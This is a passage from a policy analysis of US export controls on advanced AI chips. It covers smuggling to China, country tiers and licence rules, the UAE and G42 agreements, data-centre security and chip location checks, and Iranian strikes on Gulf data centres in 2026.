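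Diversion can also start in the United States. Fortune (2026) described allegations that a marketing executive in New York had sought partners to help move Nvidia chips to buyers in China. A licence requirement for Malaysia does not affect shipments that bypass the country.

### Partners that are also diversion risks

The five countries have different kinds of official status.

| Country | Formal status with the United States |
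|---|---|
| Thailand | Major non-NATO ally since 2003; also a treaty ally |
| Brazil | Major non-NATO ally since 2019 |
| Singapore | Major Security Cooperation Partner since 2005 |
| Indonesia | Comprehensive Strategic Partner since 2023 |
| Malaysia | Comprehensive Strategic Partner since 2025 |

Major non-NATO ally is a status in US law that makes it easier for a country to buy or borrow military equipment and join defence research. It does not commit the United States to defend the country or require the country to enforce US export controls. Singapore does not have this status, but it gives American warships and aircraft access to its bases and has ordered 20 F-35 fighters. Thailand has the status, but the United States turned down its request to buy the F-35 in 2023. American officials seem to have trusted Singapore more than its formal status suggests.

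Singapore's listing does not necessarily conflict with its partnership, because the United States can trust Singapore's armed forces with a fighter jet even while private traders in its port mishandle chips. The United States made a similar judgement about Canada in 1999, when it narrowed Canada's exemption from arms licences.

A busy trading country can also be a diversion risk while its enforcement is good. In simplified form,

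chips diverted = chips handled × share that smugglers try to divert × share of attempts that succeed.

Suppose smugglers try to divert 5% of the chips in each of two countries. The first is a trading hub that handles 100,000 chips. One attempt in five succeeds there, so the hub loses 1,000 chips, or 1%. The second is a small country that handles 2,000 chips. Four attempts in five succeed there, so it loses 80 chips, or 4%. An official would restrict the hub if judging by the number of chips lost, but the small country if judging by the share lost.

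A supplier trying to slow China's AI development has good reason to care about the total number of chips diverted. But a hub listed for its total has little chance of getting off the list. To reduce its losses to 80 chips, the hub in this example would have to stop 98.4% of attempts, up from 80%. Singapore may be in this position. It ranks high on the Peddling Peril Index, so a list based on enforcement capacity alone would probably not have included it.

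BIS also threatened countries that "tolerate" evasion of the rule with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export controls. A government that tolerates evasion is unwilling to stop it, whereas a high risk of diversion may come from weak enforcement or heavy trade. BIS was right to treat toleration and diversion risk differently, but its opening explanation gives no test for telling a government that tolerates smuggling from one that fails to catch it, and both might report very few prosecutions.

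If a friendly government is willing to stop diversion but lacks the capacity, help may achieve more than restriction. Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, made this case for Malaysia in a letter to the commerce secretary. He called the country a high-risk transshipment point but credited its officials with starting to crack down. He proposed helping Malaysia find out who really owned its new data centres, and testing anti-diversion software on chips sent there. Chips with this software could clear customs faster. A year later, BIS required licences for Malaysia. The licence requirement does not rule out help, and applications give American officials information about buyers that they would not otherwise have.

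### Replies from the listed countries

Singapore's government responded within a day. A spokesperson called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies that used their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. Singapore also offered to help with American checks and called for "trusted access" to advanced chips. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reported that two ministries were studying the details.

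Singapore's record supports the offer to some extent. Singaporean officers took part in the Megaspeed inspection in June 2025, and police later said they were investigating the company for suspected breaches of domestic law. In an earlier case, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Fortune (2025) reported that this investigation began with an anonymous tip-off, without a request from another country.

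Both investigations concern Singapore's own laws. Tan told parliament in 2025 that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expected companies to take them into account and would act against deceit. A trader who lies to a supplier about where servers are going can therefore face charges in Singapore, while one who openly rents chips to a Chinese company may have broken no law there. The two governments can cooperate closely on fraud even if they disagree about the export controls it undermines.

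Thailand's reply was the most accommodating. Kirida Bhaopichitr, the vice minister for commerce, said Thailand did not want to be a hub for sending such goods to China and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking businesses how it might affect investment. Malaysia had begun to act before the announcement. On 13 November, its trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported imported chips and, if so, whether they had done so lawfully. Ang's account includes no reply from Brazil.

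All these governments want both American chips and Chinese business. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* treats preventing diversion as a separate issue from choosing whether to align with American or Chinese technology. The new rule makes the two harder to separate. Screening data centres for smugglers is ordinary law enforcement, but turning away a large Chinese customer because Washington has not licensed the rental looks much more like taking a side.

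Data-centre companies were also unsure how to respond. Serene Nah, who runs the American company Digital Realty's Asia-Pacific business, pointed out the day after the announcement that the rule was still interim. BIS may amend it after the comment period ends on 19 January 2027, but companies have to comply in the meantime.

### Does smuggling move elsewhere?

Critics of country lists argue that smugglers respond to a restriction by moving to another country. They can point to the smuggling that appeared in Southeast Asia after BIS extended its controls in 2023. If this happens again, BIS will have to keep adding countries, and honest buyers in each of them will need licences, while about as many chips still reach China.

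Defenders of the lists reply that every move costs smugglers money. They have to find new partners and win the trust of new suppliers, and a smuggler earns, per chip,

profit = extra price in China − cost of the route.

Suppose buyers in China pay $10,000 more for a chip than buyers elsewhere, and the three cheapest smuggling routes cost $3,000, $6,000 and $12,000 per chip. If BIS closes the cheapest route, smugglers can still make $4,000 per chip by using the second. If it closes the second as well, they would lose $2,000 per chip on the third. BIS can therefore stop the smuggling by closing enough routes to make the rest unprofitable.

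The weakness in this reply is that the premium can change. As fewer chips get through, Chinese buyers may offer more for them. If the premium rises to $15,000, the third route becomes profitable again. But legal alternatives lower the premium. In January 2026, BIS eased its policy on selling roughly H200-level chips to China, and by May Nvidia was preparing to make H200s for Chinese customers. A Chinese company that can buy an H200 legally has less reason to pay a smuggler for one, though it would still pay extra for better chips.

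Research on ordinary crime suggests displacement is usually partial. In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of local crime-prevention measures. They found that crime was displaced in 26% of their observations, and that benefits spread to nearby places about as often. Chip smugglers are probably more mobile than burglars, because they are organised and the profits are large. But an operation on the scale alleged against Megaspeed needs a country where orders for tens of thousands of chips look normal, and there are few such countries without controls.

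Nobody has good enough figures to settle the dispute. Researchers would need to know how many chips leaked from each country before and after a restriction to measure displacement, and they don't have reliable numbers for either period. New cases in India, for example, might mean that smugglers had moved there or only that inspectors had started looking.

The displacement argument is much weaker against the data-centre control. A Chinese company that needs a licence to rent 1,000 H200s in Malaysia also needs one in Germany or Mexico, so it gains nothing under the rule by changing countries. But the control depends on sellers and data-centre operators knowing who their customers are, including customers in countries where BIS rarely sends inspectors.

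## Trusting an agreement, a company or a facility instead of a country

The data-centre control of November 2026 applies according to who rents the chips, regardless of the host country. Instead of judging a whole country, American officials have also relied on promises that a host government made in a negotiated deal, on the nationality and record of the company that owns the chips, and on security measures inside a particular building. They have tried these approaches mainly in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

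### Microsoft and G42

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so it is hard to trust the company without also trusting the state. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, G42 had first removed Huawei equipment from its operations, and Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used the technology.

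Microsoft's deal with G42 included an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which set binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The US and UAE governments helped to shape the agreement, but Microsoft had the contractual power to enforce it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in 2024 that the company could seek damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments.

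A contract can be more detailed than a treaty, and Microsoft's engineers were better placed than government inspectors to see what ran on G42's servers. But Microsoft had a conflict of interest, because an audit that found a serious breach could have damaged its own investment. Arbitration is also a poor remedy for leaked technology, since damages paid two years later would not bring back stolen model weights.

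### The Gulf agreements and the licences that followed

In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a broader agreement. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE's main commitments were to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion.

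In return, the United States would support a 1-gigawatt data centre, part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department said American companies would operate the data centres. Its *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* provided for a joint working group within 30 days to monitor progress.

The investment promise is fairly easy to measure but does nothing directly to keep chips secure. It may help indirectly, because Washington could freeze Emirati assets in the United States if the UAE seized a data centre. The Federal Register notice of July 2026 valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, while the White House had put it at $35 billion for 2023. The larger figure may include pledges or other kinds of holdings. The promise about diversion is more relevant to chips but harder to enforce, because neither government's announcement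 defined a breach or a penalty.

The terms agreed with Saudi Arabia are vaguer. A memorandum of November 2025 gave the kingdom access to American AI systems, with an assurance that adversaries would not be able to use them. Kelley's *U.S. and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* reported that the White House offered no further details. ARY News' *Saudi Arabia gets access to advanced US AI technology* (2025) described the memorandum's aims as more advanced chips, faster construction of data centres and joint research.

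Exporters still needed licences to ship chips under either agreement. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that negotiators were considering allowing the UAE 500,000 advanced chips a year until 2027, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. In October 2025 the United States approved exports only for American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. G42 was still waiting for approval, although it said it had "gold-standard" safeguards against diversion.

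On 19 November, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approval for G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, and BIS would monitor compliance. Each approval covered about 2.7 times the computing power that the 2025 caps would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years. The UAE's ambassador confirmed the first delivery in May 2026, a year after the agreement.

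The UAE's move to group A:5 in July 2026 opened access to chips only for approved entities, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explained in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). BIS approved the UAE's government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations. It also approved eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

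G42 and its subsidiary Core42 received approval only until 6 April 2027. To keep it after that, they must "become U.S. companies" or apply again. TNW relayed a Bloomberg report that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 declined to comment.

BIS gave several reasons for the change, including the UAE's commitment to effective export controls and its help during Operation Epic Fury, the American military operation against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also linked the decision to American strategy towards Iran. Military help is good evidence of alignment, but it does little to show whether G42 can keep track of its servers.

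| Undertaking | Who checks it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati money for US data centres | Joint working group | UAE trade minister said in July that its wider $1.4 trillion programme was ahead of schedule |
| Emirati protection against diversion | Joint working group; a BIS export control officer in the UAE | Cited by BIS in July as a reason for the move to A:5 |
| Abu Dhabi campus | Joint working group | Under construction |
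| G42's security and reporting conditions | BIS | Licence-free access until April 2027 |
| Humain's security and reporting conditions | BIS | Some systems running, more planned |

The data centres are still small compared with the plans. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported in October 2026 that the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi, 4% of the planned campus, should start operating that year. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* described AMD systems in Saudi Arabia already serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". Humain later announced another 84 megawatts with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

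### Bargaining power and its price

Negotiated deals have won concessions that a general rule probably would not have. G42 gave up Huawei equipment and agreed to let American officials monitor its clusters, and it may now give up majority ownership. Pressure and reward both contributed. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, recounts how the Biden administration supported Microsoft's deal with G42 while expanding its controls on chips.

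The 2027 expiry date preserves American leverage but makes planning difficult for G42. TNW argues that no operator can finance a multi-gigawatt project on access it has to keep earning. An Emirati official might add that each time G42 has met an American demand, it has received another.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned in 2025 that bargaining with dozens of countries at once could lead overstretched officials to give away valuable technology for trade concessions that turned out to be worth little. Alternatively, applications might pile up until exports stopped by accident.

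Officials' work could grow quickly if more countries had arrangements like the UAE's under the July 2026 rule. When a company in the UAE asks for approval, the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser. If 40 countries had such arrangements and each produced 25 requests a year, the secretary would have to decide 1,000 cases a year, or about four every working day. Officials would then have to check compliance with 40 different sets of conditions.

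This objection is weaker if the United States bargains only with the largest hosts and applies a general rule to everyone else. But other governments will ask for the terms the Gulf states received. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) described the licences as a regulatory precedent, and if many countries can use that precedent, it becomes something like a tier.

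Private bargaining also makes it hard to tell what a host country has been rewarded for. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee raised the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme, because Emirati officials and entities had invested in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, before the UAE gained access to chips. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, rejected the suggestion and said the United States wanted to export AI chips anyway. TNW noted that no one had made a finding of improper conduct. A published test for chip access would at least let outsiders check whether the UAE had met it.

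### Pax Silica and the American AI Exports programme

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate many partners across the AI supply chain, from minerals to computing power. The UAE signed the Pax Silica declaration in January 2026, and in June the United States announced initiatives to expand the effort, according to *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026).

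In November the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration. It set up five working groups to coordinate how they protect technology and infrastructure but imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. A $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama have also been proposed. Cargo checks could help prevent diversion, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) questioned how the partners would finance and monitor these commitments.

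Joining Pax Silica does not guarantee access to chips. Singapore was already a partner when BIS began requiring licences for it in November 2026. Partners also have reason to doubt how committed the United States is to them. Legis1's *State Department's Helberg Pitches "Pax Silica" to House Foreign Affairs Panel* observed that Washington was courting allies while alienating them with tariffs and its rhetoric about Greenland and Canada.

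The American AI Exports programme, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, is mainly a way to sell American AI abroad. Groups of companies can propose packages of chips, models, security measures and applications for particular countries, and the government may help with finance and diplomacy. CSET quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as wanting "the entire world to be running on an American artificial intelligence stack".

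The packages must still comply with export controls, so the programme does not replace a judgement of trust. It could make that judgement easier, because an American company that manages the whole system can see more of what customers do. That arrangement might also worry a host, which would depend on one foreign country for everything from the chips to the applications.

### Judging the company

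The simplest test of a company is where it has its headquarters. The best justification for this test is that a company's home government can put pressure on it wherever it operates. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work. A Chinese-owned data centre in Germany therefore poses a risk however good German law enforcement is.

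But a company can move its headquarters, as the AI start-up Manus did in 2025 when it moved from China to Singapore. The rule also applies to the ultimate parent, which makes evasion harder. Owners can still hide behind nominees, though, and people have disagreed sharply over whether Megaspeed has Chinese ties. The test also treats every company from a listed country alike, whatever its record.

Under the validated end user scheme, which BIS opened to data centres in 2024, officials assess the individual company. They don't have to examine the same buyer repeatedly, and a company that wants to keep its status has a reason to behave well in every country where it operates.

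The 2025 rule would have added limits on where approved companies could put their chips. A large cloud company with the most favourable status could have placed no more than 25% of its AI computing power in middle-tier countries, and no more than 7% in any one of them. American companies would also have had to keep the majority in the United States. A company with computing power equal to a million H100s could have installed the equivalent of up to 250,000 across the middle tier, including up to 70,000 in any one country, which would need about 91 megawatts.

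The 7% limit would have been hard to reconcile with the plans for Abu Dhabi. A company running the first gigawatt there by itself would have needed more than 14 gigawatts worldwide. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought the limit added little security, because the approved companies already had to meet other requirements and the 25% limit. They are probably right about diversion, since a well-run company can count its chips as easily in one country as in four. But the 7% limit also restricted how many of a company's chips a single government could seize or a single missile attack could destroy, because without it the company could put its full 25% in one country.

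BIS's 2026 list of approved companies in the UAE has no such limits and sets no maximum number of chips.

### When a host government gives an order

If a host government demands something improper, an American parent company can disconnect the data centre from its network, revoke passwords and delete model weights. It can also refuse to send spare parts or software updates.

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after the *Guardian* reported that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft could act without entering the customer's country because much of the data was on servers in the Netherlands. A military that owned the chips and kept them on its own base would have been much harder to stop. Journalists discovered the use before Microsoft acted, which shows the limits of company monitoring.

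A parent company is easier to pressure in countries where it has staff. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny after Russian officials threatened to prosecute the companies' local employees. An American engineer at headquarters could have refused the order at little personal risk, but an employee in Moscow could not. A host government that wanted access to a data centre could make the same threat against the people who hold its keys.

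Friendly governments also have legal powers over foreign companies. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law to take control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, because it feared losing production and know-how. It suspended the order in November. The Netherlands is a close American ally, and few people would call it an unreliable place to invest. A government with weaker courts could therefore take similar control of an American-owned company.

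American ownership therefore helps mainly when the parent's servers, staff and encryption keys are outside the host's reach, and it does little to stop soldiers from entering the building.

### Security inside the data centre

The most direct way to protect chips is to secure the facility where they run. Physical measures include guards, cameras, locked racks and background checks on staff. For cybersecurity, the 2025 rule drew on FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data.

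Audits work better inside one building than across a country. If 1% of the 35,000 chips in a G42 data centre were missing, an inspector who checked 300 serial numbers at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. One team might do this in a few days. Sampling shipments to every host country this way would take far more end-use checks than BIS carries out. The method works only if the inspector has an accurate list of the chips that should be there and the operator doesn't know in advance which racks the inspector will choose.

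Counting chips does not show who uses them, so an operator also has to check its customers. It can ask for company records, find out who owns the customer and watch for unusually large jobs. G42 is piloting a system that, according to the UAE Embassy, uses cryptography to track every workload on a cluster and every token, the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes. The embassy says this lets American partners check in real time that only authorised customers use the chips.

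Helberg told Congress that this could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" (quoted in Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). That seems optimistic. The system can show that an approved account used the chips, but the account may belong to a front company whose papers looked genuine. The system is also voluntary, and Emirati customers may object to a foreign government seeing so much of their business.

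Protecting model weights is harder, because a thief only has to copy them. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five levels of security and concluded that no one could yet reach the highest, which was meant to withstand the most capable states. Newer chips can keep data encrypted while they process it, to prevent the data centre's staff from reading it. In 2025, however, university researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors using physical access and equipment costing under $1,000. An attacker could then use those keys to undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Physical security at the data centre makes this difficult for a foreign spy, but the host country's own intelligence service might be able to get in.

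### Chips that report their location

A chip could also help to prove where it is. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, described a method in 2024 that relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

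maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of that server, so it cannot be in mainland China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer. Smugglers can delay an answer, but they cannot make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. A slow answer does not show where the chip is, because a legitimate data centre may have a poor connection.

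The method has other weaknesses. Someone who extracted the key could put it in another machine near the server and send the chip to China. Smugglers could also keep a chip offline. The supplier would notice that it had stopped responding but would not know where it had gone. And a chip that stays in Malaysia passes every test even if a Chinese company is renting it.

The technology is partly available. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software that lets customers monitor their chips, including their location, starting with its Blackwell generation. A buyer who plans to smuggle chips has no reason to install it, so it would do much more to prevent diversion if it were compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location verification on exported advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law. It would also require exporters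 to report credible signs of diversion to BIS. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

Opponents fear that tracking would create security flaws or put off buyers. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Location checks can work without revealing what a chip is computing or allowing anyone to turn it off, but a foreign customer may find this hard to verify.

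### Which risks remain with the host

Security at a data centre reduces some of the six hosting risks much more than others.

| Risk | What checks on the facility can do | What still depends on the host state |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | A lot: audits and location checks can reveal missing chips | Investigating thefts and recovering chips |
| Remote access | A lot, if the operator can identify its real customers | Reliable company records; letting the operator turn customers away |
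| Theft of model weights | Much against outside spies, less against state agencies with access to the building | Restraining its own intelligence services |
| Seizure | Little: the operator can delete data and disconnect the site | Keeping its promise not to take the site |
| Harmful use by the host | Some if the government rents from a company, very little if it owns the chips | Its laws and the conduct of its agencies |
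| Attack on the site | Little: stronger buildings and backups elsewhere | Air defence and relations with its neighbours |

The UAE shows why the lower rows matter. BIS lets the country's armed forces obtain AI chips without a licence, although restrictions on weapons and other barred uses still apply. Audits of G42's servers don't cover chips on a military base. Iran has also threatened the Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi, which is for OpenAI. American ownership would not protect it from a missile attack, and might make one more likely.

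A remote lock could reduce the risk of seizure. Engineers could design chips to stop working unless the supplier renewed their authorisation every few months, so chips seized by a government would soon be useless. But the supplier could also withhold renewal during a quarrel over tariffs or a war, even if the host had kept all its promises. A government that planned to run hospitals or public services on the chips would have good reason to refuse them.

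## Whether tiers can last when hosts and suppliers change course

A tier is stable if the reasons for a country's place in it hold for as long as people use what they built because of that place. A tier may outlast a set of chips and still be a poor basis for planning the building that houses them. The host's circumstances can change, as they did in the Gulf when Iran attacked data centres there in 2026. The supplier can also change its policy, as the United States did several times between January 2025 and November 2026.

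### Service lives and election cycles

Large cloud companies write off the cost of their servers over about five or six years. Some AI chips stop being worth running sooner, because newer ones do the same work with less electricity. The building, with its substation and cooling plant, can last 15 years or more.

Suppose a data centre opens in 2027 and its operator replaces the chips every five years. It will need new chips in 2032 and 2037. By 2042, when the data centre is 15 years old, the United States will have held four more presidential elections, and most democratic hosts will have held at least three national elections. BIS can suspend or revoke export licences without notice, and it normally issues them for four years, so a licence for the first set of chips would expire before the operator needed the second.

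### How long a correct list stays correct

Assume that every country starts in its proper tier, and that each year there is a 3% chance that a country's proper tier changes. The chance that its original place is still correct after n years, with no change along the way, is

0.97ⁿ.

If a country's placement has a 0.97 chance of staying correct each year, the chance that it is still correct is 0.86 after five years and 0.63 after 15. BIS had 18 countries in its top tier in January 2025. If changes in different countries are independent, the chance that all 18 placements stay correct for five years is 0.97^(18 × 5), or about 0.06. These results depend heavily on the assumed annual rate.

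| Yearly chance of change | One country, 5 years | One country, 15 years | All 18 countries, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 3% | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.21 | Under 0.001 |

A list with errors may still be useful. At 3% a year, only about 2.5 of the 18 countries would be in the wrong tier after five years.

The developer of a single data centre worries mainly about demotion. If half of all changes are demotions, the yearly chance of one is 1.5%, and the chance of at least one in the ten years before the second replacement of chips is about 14%. A demotion in that period would cut the building off from new chips well before it wears out. A lender might accept that risk, but would probably charge more for the loan.

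### What the real rate might be

Nobody has measured how often a country's proper tier changes. BIS's upper Strategic Trade Authorization list changed only once between 2011 and January 2025, when India's promotion raised the total from 36 countries to 37. That suggests a very low rate of one change in about 490 country-years, or 0.2% a year. But the list records when officials acted, and they don't always act when circumstances change. For example, BIS left Turkey on the list after the Pentagon had expelled the country from the F-35 programme.

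An estimate based on political turnover gives a higher figure. If the governing party in a host country changes every six years on average, and one change in five alters foreign policy enough to matter, the rate is 1 in 30, or a little over 3% a year. Both inputs are guesses, but Leeds's findings about broken treaties suggest that such turnovers do matter.

Some risks change faster than others. Customs services improve or decline over years, so a tier placement based on a host's enforcement capacity should be fairly stable. But the host's intentions can change with one election, and the risk of an attack can change in a day.

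Independence is a poor assumption because wars, trade disputes and new smuggling routes usually affect several countries together. If the whole 3% risk came from shocks that hit all 18 countries at once, the list would have a 0.86 probability of staying wholly correct for five years, instead of 0.06, and a 0.14 probability of being wrong about all 18. The expected number of misplaced countries would still be about 2.5. If shared shocks and national events each contributed half the risk, the probability that the list stayed wholly correct would be about 0.24.

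Officials would need to prepare differently for the two kinds of change. Routine reviews can deal with countries that drift out of their tiers one by one. If a shock changes the proper tier of half the listed countries within a week, officials will need a way to amend the rules quickly, at a time when review staff will be very busy.

### The attacks on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for a joint American and Israeli military campaign. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, called the attack the first physical one on public cloud infrastructure. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026).

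AWS divides each of its regions into zones, separate groups of data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. But a second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had already moved by then, many using backups.

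Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that cruise missiles had later struck the Bahrain site and that AWS would not say when either location would reopen. It also reported that, more than a year after the announcement, OpenAI had not signed a lease for the one-fifth share it planned to take of the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi.

RUSI suggested several reasons for the attacks. They damaged the Gulf states' reputation as safe places to invest, hurt companies that matter to the American stock market and disrupted banking and payments for ordinary people. Iran may also have hoped to interfere with military computing, or to learn about it, but RUSI thought it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the buildings were used for military work. An Iranian news agency later published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure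 of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia.

American ownership, which reassures the supplier about diversion and remote access, therefore made the sites more attractive targets for Iran. A host that had feared being drawn into its supplier's wars would feel vindicated. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) goes further, arguing that Washington made investment in data centres a "loyalty test" for Gulf governments and then gave the buildings a military use. But the Gulf governments had lobbied hard for the chips, and they hosted American bases long before they had AI data centres.

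Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, relayed a Reuters report that UAE officials were replacing the single ten-square-mile campus with smaller sites across the country. In April, Iran's armed forces had released a video naming the campus as a target, with a map showing it beside an air base used by American aircraft. The protections under discussion include underground halls, blast-resistant concrete and air defences, with the most sensitive military computing inside mountains. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or what it would cost.

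Spreading data centres across several sites limits the damage one missile can do. If the UAE divided five gigawatts of capacity equally among ten sites, a strike that destroyed one of them would remove 10% of the capacity. But inspectors would have ten sites to audit, and the operator would have to find trustworthy staff for each.

Investors have not left the Gulf. Combs (2026) reported in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* that speakers at a forum in June said major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the region, though this was before AWS admitted that some data was permanently lost. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) described the Amazon outages as a test of the region's ambitions.

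BIS promoted the UAE to group A:5 four months after the first strikes, partly for its help during the war. The war had given more reason to trust the Emirati government, but it had also weakened the case for putting expensive equipment within range of Iranian drones. Both judgements may be sound, but BIS could not reflect both in a single country status.

### How American policy changed

Host governments also have to ask whether they can rely on the supplier. These were the main changes in US chip policy between January 2025 and November 2026.

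| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | BIS issues the three-tier rule, with licences required worldwide |
| April 2025 | The government requires licences to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the tiers; the president announces chip deals in the Gulf |
| July–August 2025 | The government lets H20 sales to China resume, and Nvidia agrees to hand over 15% of the revenue |
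| January 2026 | BIS drops the presumption of denial for H200-class exports to China |
| July 2026 | BIS moves the UAE to group A:5 |
| November 2026 | BIS formally ends the tiers and requires licences for five more countries |

A developer in Malaysia would have started this period with no licence requirement for most buyers. It would then have faced a national cap due to apply in May 2025, an 18-month pause in enforcement, and a new licence requirement that took effect three days after BIS announced it. All this happened in 22 months, about as long as it takes to build a large data centre. Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the November rule could end the region's data-centre boom. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, was still building a large data centre in the Malaysian district of Kota Tinggi in October.

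Some of the uncertainty came from poor communication. Mondaq noted that exporters waited a year for BIS to confirm that its pause had not suspended the headquarters test.

The January 2026 change for China was probably the hardest for other hosts to understand. Under the policy in the Federal Register (2026), BIS considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, limits that the H200 meets. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders. An independent laboratory based in the United States must test a sample from each shipment before export. The buyer must screen its remote customers.

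BIS also capped sales of each product to China and Macau at half the number sold for use in the United States. If American customers had bought a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China, though BIS can still refuse any application. That ceiling is ten times what the 2025 rule would have allowed Poland, a NATO ally, over three years under the standard cap. A Polish official comparing the two numbers might well question the value of being an ally.

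The new policy covered only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of a licence for H200s in Shenzhen than for the same chips in Malaysia. One argument for this difference is that BIS can count and test chips that leave the United States directly, while offshore sites would be outside the 50% limit. But Southeast Asian governments were being asked to keep Chinese companies away from chips that those companies could now apply to use at home.

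Few of these changes broke a promise, because an export regulation sets out the current law without committing the government to keep it. By the definition of reliability used here, the United States could change its rules often and still be a reliable supplier. Its aims also changed less than its methods. Both administrations wanted to stop Chinese developers from catching up and to keep the most capable systems in American hands. Some changes, including the removal of the caps, also helped hosts.

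That would give little comfort to a developer with a 15-year loan. While the tiers were still on the books, Muzikarova wrote in *America's AI iron curtain hurting allies* that central and eastern European countries had put long-term plans and many investments on hold because they depended on decisions in Washington. BIS later removed the caps she objected to, but another policy change does not make policy more predictable. In May 2025, the law firm Steptoe welcomed the relief for the technology industry but warned that companies needed more information about a replacement rule to plan ahead.

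### Greenland and Ukraine

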